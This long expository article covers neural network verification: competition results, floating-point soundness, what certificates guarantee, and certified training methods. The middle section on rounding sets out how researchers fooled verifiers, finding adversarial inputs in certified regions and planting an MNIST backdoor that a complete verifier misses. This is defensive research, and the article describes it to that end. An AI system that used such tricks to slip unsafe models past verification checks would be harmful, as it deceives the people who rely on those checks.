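On its own seven benchmarks, α,β-CROWN scored slightly less than Vibecheck, partly because it lost 150 points for one wrong answer. PyRAT did much worse on these seven than on the rest, averaging 54 points per benchmark compared with 84. The seven benchmarks therefore widened α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT but did not decide the winner.

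The effect of tuning is harder to measure, because each tool competes with settings chosen by its own developers. Many leading tools contain several methods with many parameters, and Brix and colleagues note that performance can vary greatly with the choice of methods and parameters. The 2021 and 2022 rules allowed teams to tune for each benchmark and, in practice, for each network. α,β-CROWN's scores therefore reflect its developers' expertise, and a newcomer might get worse results. Tuning is not essential for a high place, however, since NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and its developers say it needs none.

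Continuity probably helped α,β-CROWN too. Huan Zhang, first author on the CROWN paper, was on the α,β-CROWN team in 2021 and still co-led it in 2026. The team kept extending one tool, built around auto_LiRPA, a general library that computes bounds for many types of network. ETH Zurich replaced ERAN with a new verifier, MN-BaB, after 2021. In 2022 MN-BaB had the same main techniques as the winner, including GPU bound propagation, optimised slopes, split multipliers and extra constraints, but the lab does not appear to have entered it again.

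Vibecheck's results suggest that a long head start is now less of an advantage. Its developers took two months to come close to α,β-CROWN, which had at least five years of work behind it. However, they could draw on published methods, and most of the benchmarks dated from 2024 or earlier. The gap was wider on Kaulen's new benchmark, where Vibecheck produced 22 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 27.

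## What does a certificate guarantee, and what does it leave out?

A certificate is a verifier's proof that a network's answer stays the same throughout one perturbation region. VNN-COMP accepts such a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a wrong proof can go unnoticed. Rounding errors and bugs can cause wrong proofs. Even a correct proof covers only the inputs and the property in its specification.

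### How rounding can break a proof

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Adding 1 to 10¹⁷ therefore gives 10¹⁷ again, and the order of a sum can change its result:

(10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ = 0, but (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 = 1.

A network adds up many products in an order that depends on the software and hardware, so the same weights can give slightly different scores on a CPU and a GPU.

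Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to find adversarial examples in regions that a verifier had declared safe. They trained small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a mixed-integer solver. Their attack works as follows:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust on it.
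2. Find the image in the perturbation region where the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Repeatedly add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping those that reduce the lead, until rounding errors tip the classification.

They started from 32 images in each of two datasets and tried five implementations of convolution, for a total of 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82, including 32 that used Winograd convolution, which is faster than the other implementations but has larger rounding errors.

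CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. This margin is not guaranteed, since Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave a false proof. One of the network's two scores is always 10⁻⁷, and the other comes from a ReLU that always outputs 0 in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors can raise that ReLU's output above 10⁻⁷ and change the network's answer. Jia and Rinard also reject verifying a slightly larger ε as a safeguard, because the network's designer can amplify the rounding errors.

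A dishonest supplier could exploit this to get an unsafe network approved. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues turned the sum above into a switch, using a neuron that adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. The running network added the 1 last and got 1, which turned the switch on. MIPVerify's solver added the numbers in a different order and got 0, so it checked the network with the switch off.

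Zombori and colleagues built the switch into an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its prediction to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. But with ε = 0.1, an attacker can trigger it on any image, and the network's error under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported an error under attack of 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

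Weights as large as 10¹⁷ look suspicious, but replacing them with smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers still fooled MIPVerify in nearly all tests. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value, so that the two large terms no longer cancelled. This disables the backdoor permanently in about half of all cases. In one case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

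### Bounds that allow for rounding

Like DeepZ and DeepPoly, PyRAT guards against rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It does this at every operation, so its interval always contains the exact result, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024). This mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to save time.

The result that a deployed network computes can fall outside an interval that contains the exact result. Jia and Rinard note that DeepZ and DeepPoly's approach works for implementations that calculate each weighted sum directly. Winograd convolution or a chip with lower precision would invalidate the guarantee or require a different analysis. They therefore want developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

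A supplier could design a network that is robust in exact arithmetic but fails on the customer's hardware. A verifier that bounds only the exact-arithmetic outputs would produce a correct proof that doesn't apply to the deployed program.

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding numerical error by quantizing the network, which restricts its weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error entirely, so the verifier and the network compute the same thing. When they wrote, researchers had done much less work on training and verifying robust quantized networks.

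### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

A verifier that is sound in theory can also have bugs in its code. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs of every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, image networks built on the same architecture as language models. No participating tool found a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The benchmark was poorly suited to exposing such errors because the α,β-CROWN team had removed images for which an attack succeeded.

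*SoundnessBench* (2024) is a benchmark where the correct answer is known in advance. Zhou, Shen and colleagues, including Huan Zhang, who co-leads α,β-CROWN, picked a random point near the edge of each test input's perturbation region. They trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make it robust on the rest of the region. They then attacked every network with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They kept only the counterexamples in regions where every attack failed.

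This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. On one of them, a change of about 0.00026 per input was enough on average to make the network classify a hidden counterexample correctly, which helps explain why attacks missed them.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced up to ten false proofs, depending on how they split the problem, all on networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29, on the vision transformers and a tanh network. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the pooling windows lie side by side. When this wasn't the case, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. The developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

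PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims on the networks they supported. But passing the test does not prove that a verifier is sound, and a tool that always answered "unknown" would also pass. Zhou and colleagues also included inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume that every property was false. The results on these inputs also show how much each verifier can prove. On networks with a single convolutional layer, PyRAT proved the property for 25% of these inputs, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN when it split on neurons. SoundnessBench was part of VNN-COMP's regular track in 2025.

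### Counterexamples and checkable proofs

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, but rounding causes problems here too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance. In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0, where y is 2.0002. A competition could then accept both a proof that y ≤ 2 and this point as a counterexample to it.

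The 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any tool that claimed a proof.
- If it does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof.

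ONNX Runtime also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its output may differ from the exact one. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the category of an input very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation. The rule makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but it does not guarantee that another implementation would give the same result for the same input.

Proofs would be easier to trust if a separate, simpler program could check them. In 2022, Isac and colleagues developed a verifier whose proofs can be checked this way. For a branch-and-bound proof, the evidence can consist of the case splits and, for each final case, the multipliers that combine its constraints into the required bound. In the two-neuron example, if both ReLUs are active, y equals 2x₁, so multiplying the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 proves y ≤ 2. The checker only has to confirm such calculations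 and check that the cases cover every input, without repeating the search.

Zhou and colleagues point out that such proofs are tied to a particular verifier, so they cannot be used to test most other tools. A checked proof about exact arithmetic also does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

### Does certified robustness provide security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that current guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change, but does not show that the class is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input.

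Suppose a classifier takes a single number and answers A below 0.5 and B above it. The original input is 0.3, and A is correct. An attacker changes the input to 0.7, and the classifier answers B. A verifier can certify this wrong answer for any ε below 0.2, just as it could certify the correct answer at 0.3, so the certificate alone doesn't show which input was attacked. Cullen and colleagues also describe a classifier that gives every input the same class, which makes it useless even though it would have a certificate everywhere.

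Researchers avoid this problem in experiments because they know the correct labels, and certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images. The operator of a deployed system usually doesn't know the labels.

The position paper also argues that certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see them. It adds that attackers don't have to stay within an ℓ∞ ball. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change many pixels by far more than ε, even though a person sees the same object. The guarantee doesn't cover other attacks, such as planting a backdoor during training or stealing a model.

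Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified region. This guarantee is narrow, but it rules out all such changes within that region, including those that no known attack can find. Suppose a network has a certified accuracy of 60% on test images representative of those it will receive. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε then cannot push its accuracy much below 60%, whatever method they use. Defences without proofs guarantee no minimum accuracy, and researchers have repeatedly broken them with new attacks.

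In the example with the single number, a certificate for 0.3 with ε = 0.1 would cover inputs up to 0.4, so the attacker has to change the input by more than ε to reach 0.7. The value of the guarantee therefore depends largely on whether ε matches how much the input can really change, which the proof cannot establish. For a sensor with a known maximum error, ε can come from the data sheet, but someone who wants to fool an image classifier has little reason to stay within ε.

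### Rotation and scaling

One response is to certify other kinds of change, such as rotation. DeepPoly's proof for rotated images relied on boxes, which bound each pixel separately and so ignore the fact that all the pixels depend on the same angle.

Suppose t, which lies between −1 and 1, describes the rotation, and two pixels have the values 0.5 + 0.3t and 0.5 − 0.3t. Their sum is always 1, but a box allows any sum from 0.4 to 1.6. Linear bounds in t would keep the sum exact.

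DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues at the SRI Lab presented in 2019, computes such bounds for rotation, scaling and combinations of geometric changes. A pixel's value follows a curve as a parameter, such as the rotation angle, changes. DeepG fits a lower and an upper line to the pixel's values at sampled parameters. It then calculates how far the value could cross these lines between samples, and shifts the lines by that amount so that they hold for every parameter in the range. A verifier such as DeepPoly can carry the region between the lines through the network.

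Such a certificate covers a change that a camera might produce, but only for one image and a chosen range of parameters.

### Aircraft and controllers

When the inputs are physical quantities, a specification can cover much more than the surroundings of one example. In the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Lemesle and colleagues describe one property that Reluplex checked. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The property covers every such encounter because the directions can take any allowed value.

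Unlike image classifiers, the ACAS Xu networks replace a lookup table, so they have a complete specification. For every input, the network's decision must be one that the table allows.

Benchmarks in the 2025 competition extend this approach to controllers. In one, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Nobody can define the set of all runway images in terms of pixels, so the benchmark puts an image generator in front of the controller. The inputs are then the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier must prove that the steering command stays close to that of a simpler linear model. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may differ from real camera images.

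Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. It uses a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If the function's value falls at every step from every state in a region, the controller brings the drone back to its resting point. This property covers the whole system over time, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a single decision. But the benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the network does so.

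Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark of three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor data. Kaulen and colleagues report that the properties to verify include robustness when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, and "if-then" rules that require the estimate to be in a given range for certain inputs. Collins presents the benchmark as a realistic use case for future avionics, where certification authorities would have to approve the networks.

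MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, added an interface to α,β-CROWN in its 2026a release. Its example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* checks that an ACAS Xu network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. It first rescales the network's weights to match the competition version. This doesn't change the advice in exact arithmetic, but it can change the rounding.

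The benchmark and the interface are evidence of industrial interest and of commercial tools, not that any aircraft flies with a verified network.

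## How can a network be trained so that its robustness is provable?

Certified training uses a verifier's bounds to train a network, so that the finished network is easier to verify. The SRI Lab's first such method was DiffAI, which produced the networks on which DeepZ and GPUPoly achieved their best-known results.

### Robust training as a min-max problem

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. If zⱼ is the score of class j and k is the correct class, it is

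L = log(1 + Σ e^(zⱼ − zₖ)), summed over all classes j ≠ k.

The loss is close to 0 when the correct class leads by a wide margin, and it grows as other classes catch up.

Robust training minimises the loss at the worst point of each perturbation region. With θ for the weights, the problem is

minimise over θ: the average over all training images x of max L(f_θ(x + δ), k), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

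Finding the inner maximum exactly is about as hard as complete verification, so training methods replace it with an estimate.

Adversarial training estimates the maximum from below. An attack picks a perturbation δ, and the network trains on L(f_θ(x + δ), k). The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that raise the loss and moves it back into the region if it leaves. PGD can miss the worst point. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search of the same region, with ε = 0.1, found an image that the network classified as a 2.

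Certified training estimates the maximum from above. A verifier computes a lower bound mⱼ on the correct class's lead over each other class j. Since the loss only grows when a lead shrinks,

max L ≤ log(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ)).

Suppose there are two classes, an attack reduces the lead to 1, and a verifier can only guarantee that the lead never falls below −1. The adversarial loss is then 0.31 and the certified loss is 1.31, and the true worst-case loss lies between them. If training pushes the certified loss on an image below log 2 (about 0.69), every mⱼ must be positive, so the network is provably robust on that image.

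### DiffAI trains through the abstract domain

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, observed that the verifier's calculation can be part of the function that training minimises. The box rules, for example, consist of matrix multiplications, absolute values and maxima with zero. These have derivatives almost everywhere, so gradient descent can work out how each weight affects the final bounds. One training step works as follows:

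1. Take a batch of training images and enclose each image's perturbation region in a shape from the abstract domain.
2. Carry the shapes through the network with the abstract transformers.
3. Compute the lowest lead of the correct class that the final shape allows, and from it the worst-case loss.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights by backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks.
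5. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and continue with the next batch.

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how certified training differs from adversarial training. Suppose it has an adjustable weight w, so that a = x₁ + w·x₂, b = x₁ − w·x₂ and y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). Setting w = 1 gives the original network, and the property to prove is still y ≤ 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2 for every w between 0 and 1, so even a perfect attack gives no reason to change w. The box bound, however, is 2 + 2w. Gradient descent on this bound lowers w, and once w reaches 0.25, boxes can prove the property with little compute. Lowering w also makes y respond less to x₂, which can reduce accuracy if x₂ carries useful information.

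DiffAI came with several abstract transformers, including boxes and zonotopes, that trade speed against precision. Earlier attempts at provably robust training had used networks with at most two convolutional layers, while the SRI Lab used DiffAI to train ConvSuper, the MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists DiffAI's best published results from 2018. Clean accuracy was 99.0% and certified accuracy 96.6% on MNIST with ε = 0.1, compared with 62.0% and 52.2% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255.

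In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) extended DiffAI to networks with 34 and 100 layers (ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100). They added abstract layers, which adjust the precision of the analysis at chosen points in the network, and a small language for writing training objectives that mix abstract and ordinary losses. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues credit this work with a clean accuracy of 40.2% and a certified accuracy of 23.2%. DiffAI could train very deep networks, but they misclassified most unperturbed photographs.

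### IBP training makes boxes tight

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is another name for the box analysis. Mirman and colleagues had already trained with boxes, but Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind showed that boxes alone could beat more precise relaxations if the training was set up carefully, which they did by changing three things.

They used the cross-entropy loss above, which gave a higher certified accuracy than the alternatives they tried. They also merged the last layer with the comparison of scores, so that the boxes bound the difference between two scores directly, as DeepZ and DeepPoly do.

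The most important change was a schedule. Boxes are extremely loose on an untrained network, and minimising their bound from the start often fails. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0 and raised it slowly, and they mixed the certified loss with the ordinary one:

loss = κ · L(clean image) + (1 − κ) · L(worst case allowed by the boxes).

The weight κ starts at 1, which gives ordinary training, and falls to ½. The final training ε could also exceed the test ε. For MNIST tests with ε = 0.3, training used ε = 0.4.

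Box bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues, which trains on linear relaxations like Fast-Lin's. IBP's speed let Gowal and colleagues train a network with 230,000 hidden units and try many settings. The table shows their best results. A mixed-integer solver produced the certified accuracies in the fifth column, with a linear relaxation as a fallback.

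| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy, solver | Certified accuracy, boxes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 98.3% | 89.7% | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 70.2% | 54.9% | 50.0% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% | 31.6% |

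On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the best certified accuracy Gowal and colleagues had found in earlier work was 80.7%. In most rows, boxes proved almost as much as the solver, although they are the loosest domain and prove very little on ordinary networks. Training had changed the weights so that the boxes fitted tightly, as in the two-neuron example.

The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear. With ε = 2/255, IBP certified fewer images than DiffAI did, and fewer than the 53.9% that Wong and colleagues had reached. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's team that the result for 8/255 required an additional adversarial training loss that was not in the published recipe. Without it, the solver certified only 27.1%. The IBP network for 8/255 classified 49.5% of the clean images correctly, compared with 83.3% for a network with ordinary training.

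Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes, which they shrank to 64 × 64 pixels. Certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was 6.1%. A classifier that always gives the same answer would get 0.1%, so they could claim the first non-trivial guarantee on this dataset. But clean accuracy was only 16.0%, compared with 48.5% for adversarial training.

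A network trained with boxes can be hard to verify with other methods. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and ε = 0.3, and boxes certified 89.3% of the test images. CROWN, which is usually much tighter, certified 34.7%, and the relaxation of Wong and colleagues certified 2.2%. One reason is that the linear lower bounds these relaxations place on a ReLU's output can be negative, whereas a box's lower bound never is.

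### CROWN-IBP steadies the start of training

Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the speed of IBP but avoid its loose bounds early on, which often made training diverge. Full CROWN bounds would be much tighter at that stage, but they are too slow for training because CROWN traces every hidden neuron back to the input.

CROWN-IBP computes the intervals of all the hidden neurons with boxes and uses these intervals to draw the lines around each unstable ReLU. It then uses back-substitution only to bound the correct class's leads over the other classes. A network for MNIST or CIFAR-10 has just ten classes, so this takes about ten times as much computation as running the network once, however many hidden neurons there are.

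Training uses a weighted average of the two bounds on each lead:

m = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP.

Both bounds are sound, so their average is too. In the original two-neuron network, boxes bound y by 4 and CROWN-IBP bounds it by 3, so β = ½ gives 3.5. Training usually starts with β = 1 and lowers it to 0 while ε rises. Zhang and colleagues moved away from the tighter bound because they had noticed that training with linear relaxations kept the weights small at large ε, and they suspected that this left the network too little capacity. They kept β at 1 throughout only for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255.

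On MNIST with ε = 0.3, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 91.5% for IBP on the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 33.1% and a clean accuracy of 46.0%, compared with 29.2% and 41.6% for IBP. With ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was 54.0%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 44.1% certified for Gowal's network using boxes, but Gowal had certified 50.0% for the same network using a solver, so a large part of the apparent gain came from the choice of verifier.

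CROWN-IBP also did consistently better than IBP across 17 small and medium-sized architectures on CIFAR-10 and 18 on MNIST, with schedules of different lengths. Without the ordinary loss, IBP failed to converge on some of the networks when ε rose quickly.

### A shorter warm-up

These methods still needed a long warm-up, the phase in which ε rises to its final value. A later version of CROWN-IBP took 2,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, 900 of them for the warm-up. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced the need for a long warm-up to two problems.

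One was the random weights at the start. A neuron with n inputs adds up n intervals, each scaled by the size of a weight, so the expected width of its own interval is n · E|w| times the average width of its inputs. The ReLU then halves the width on average. For example, [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3] and its mirror image [−3, 1] becomes [0, 1], so a total width of 8 shrinks to 4. From one layer to the next, the intervals therefore grow by a factor of

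(n/2) · E|w|.

With Xavier initialisation, a standard way to choose starting weights, a layer with n inputs multiplies the width of the intervals by √n/4. This factor is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs, and the factors of successive layers multiply. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. This makes E|w| equal to 2/n and the factor equal to 1, so the intervals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer.

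The other problem was dead neurons, which are ReLUs that are inactive over the whole region and so always output 0. Their output interval has width zero, the tightest possible, so minimising the box bound pushes neurons into this state, where they carry no information and block the gradient. Shi and colleagues found that batch normalisation counteracts this. It shifts and rescales a layer's values across each batch of images, which moves the centres of the intervals towards zero. Earlier work had used it in only some layers or none, and Shi and colleagues added it to every layer. During the warm-up they also penalised growing intervals and a poor balance between active and inactive neurons.

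Shi and colleagues derive the starting weights without accounting for batch normalisation, which changes the widths again. They acknowledge this but found in tests that their initialisation still helped.

With these changes, a network trained for 160 passes reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. That was slightly better than the best earlier results on the same architecture, with 20 to 60 times less total training compute. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 80 passes gave a certified accuracy of 17.6% with ε = 1/255.

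### COLT attacks the relaxation

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) introduced convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), which runs an attack inside the region that the verifier has to cover.

In the first stage, COLT trains the whole network adversarially. In stage j, it freezes the first j layers and encloses everything they can output for an image in a zonotope. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) later adopted this procedure. An attack then searches for values of the zonotope's noise terms that make the remaining layers give a wrong answer, much as an ordinary attack searches for pixel values, and COLT trains those layers on the points the attack finds. It then freezes one more layer and repeats. To avoid an abrupt change, each stage gradually shifts from the previous stage's loss to the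 new one.

In the original two-neuron network, the zonotope after the ReLUs contains the point where both ReLUs output 1.5, which makes y equal to 3. No input produces this point, so an ordinary attack never finds it, but it stops the verifier from proving y ≤ 2.5. COLT would find this point and adjust the output layer to keep y low there too.

COLT's loss is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The region is too large, which raises the estimate, but the attack may miss the region's worst point, which lowers it. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and a verifier has to prove it after training.

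On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, COLT reached a certified accuracy of 60.5% and a clean accuracy of 78.4%. The best competing results at the time were CROWN-IBP's 54.0% and 71.5%. COLT improved both by more than six percentage points, although certified training usually improves one at the expense of the other.

COLT needs far more computation for verification than IBP. In the notes to their code, Balunović and Vechev warn that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, although users can split the work across machines. Training is also laborious because it goes through the network layer by layer. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), COLT's developers chose a different training ε for each stage, and COLT did especially well only at small ε.

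*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) identifies a weakness in the approach itself. When the region is loose, an attack easily finds damaging points deep inside it, and training on these points doesn't necessarily tighten the region. COLT adds penalty terms to keep the region small, whereas the paper's method, AdvIBP, minimises a certified loss alongside the loss from the attack.

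## Why do looser bounds often train better networks, and what did later methods change?

IBP trains networks with boxes, the loosest relaxation, yet these networks often reach higher certified accuracy than those trained with DeepZ or DeepPoly. The best-supported explanation is that tighter relaxations produce a loss that is harder to minimize with gradient descent. The most successful later methods still use boxes, but their training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

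### The paradox

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for a normally trained MNIST network. The last three columns show certified accuracy after certified training, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

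| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | out of memory |

hBox is a hybrid that carries formulas exactly through affine layers and stable ReLUs, like a zonotope, but uses a plain interval for the output of an unstable ReLU. CROWN-IBP here kept its tighter bounds until the end of training instead of moving over to boxes. It was also the only relaxation that ever beat boxes, with 41.1% against 40.4% for a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

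If one relaxation is always tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies, on any network. That includes the best network that training with the looser one could produce, so a perfect search over the weights would do at least as well with the tighter relaxation. hBox is provably tighter than boxes but did worse, which means that gradient descent did not find the best weights.

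### Jumps and sensitivity

Gradient descent updates the network's weights using the slope of the loss at their current values. Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties of a relaxation that can make this slope misleading.

The first is discontinuity. For example, the network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1 has one neuron, an input x between −1 and 1, and a single weight w. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1. If w is at most 0, DeepPoly's area rule chooses slope 0 for the lower line, and the lower bound on y is 1. If w is positive, the rule chooses slope 1, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1, and a gradient step to raise it would increase w, although reducing w to 0 would raise the bound to 1.

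CROWN and CROWN-IBP have the same jumps. hBox has other jumps, which occur when an unstable ReLU becomes stable. Jovanović and colleagues proved that the bounds of boxes and DeepZ never jump.

The second property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. Suppose all first-layer weights move a distance δ in the direction of the gradient. The box rules only add, scale and cut off at zero, so their bounds consist of straight pieces when plotted against δ. DeepZ also multiplies by the slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on δ. Its bounds are ratios of polynomials, and the degree can grow with every layer. For H hidden layers of M neurons, Jovanović and colleagues derive a maximum degree of

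2 · 3^(H−1) · M^H,

which is 60,000 for two layers of 100 neurons. This is an upper limit, and the actual curve may be much simpler. But functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. CROWN has the same limit as DeepZ, and CROWN-IBP's is lower but still grows with M^H. hBox is as insensitive as boxes.

Every relaxation in the table except boxes is therefore discontinuous, sensitive or both. Five relaxations are too few to establish the cause, because they differ in other ways too. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more direct test with boxes they had deliberately loosened. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount at both ends before each ReLU. The other widened it by an amount that repeatedly rose from zero to the same maximum and jumped back as the ends of the interval moved. The second version was always at least as tight, but it was discontinuous.

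With a maximum of 1, the version without jumps reached 80.0% certified accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network. The tighter version did better when the jumps were rare, reaching 81.8%, but worse when they were a thousand times as frequent, reaching only 57.0%.

Removing the jumps from an existing relaxation proved difficult. If DeepPoly always uses slope 1 for unstable ReLUs, it no longer jumps where u = −l, but a new jump appears where a neuron becomes inactive. Using slope 1 for inactive neurons as well removes that jump but makes the bounds much looser. Both variants trained worse than the original, and none of the modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried outperformed boxes.

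### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should let tighter relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute in Sofia. They replaced the loss L at weights θ with its average over randomly perturbed weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

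This average has no jumps. In the one-neuron example, the smoothed bound falls gradually from about 1 to about 0 as w passes zero, so its slope near zero points in the right direction. σ has to be chosen carefully. On a small three-layer MNIST or CIFAR-type network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

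Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimated it in two ways. One method, PGPE, draws random changes eᵢ, evaluates the loss at θ + eᵢ and θ − eᵢ, and adds up the eᵢ weighted by the difference between the two losses. It needs no derivatives, but it needs many loss evaluations, and some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. The table shows certified accuracy for a three-layer network with only a few thousand weights. This time the complete verifier MN-BaB certified every network, whichever relaxation was used in training.

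| Dataset | ε | Boxes, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | Boxes, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

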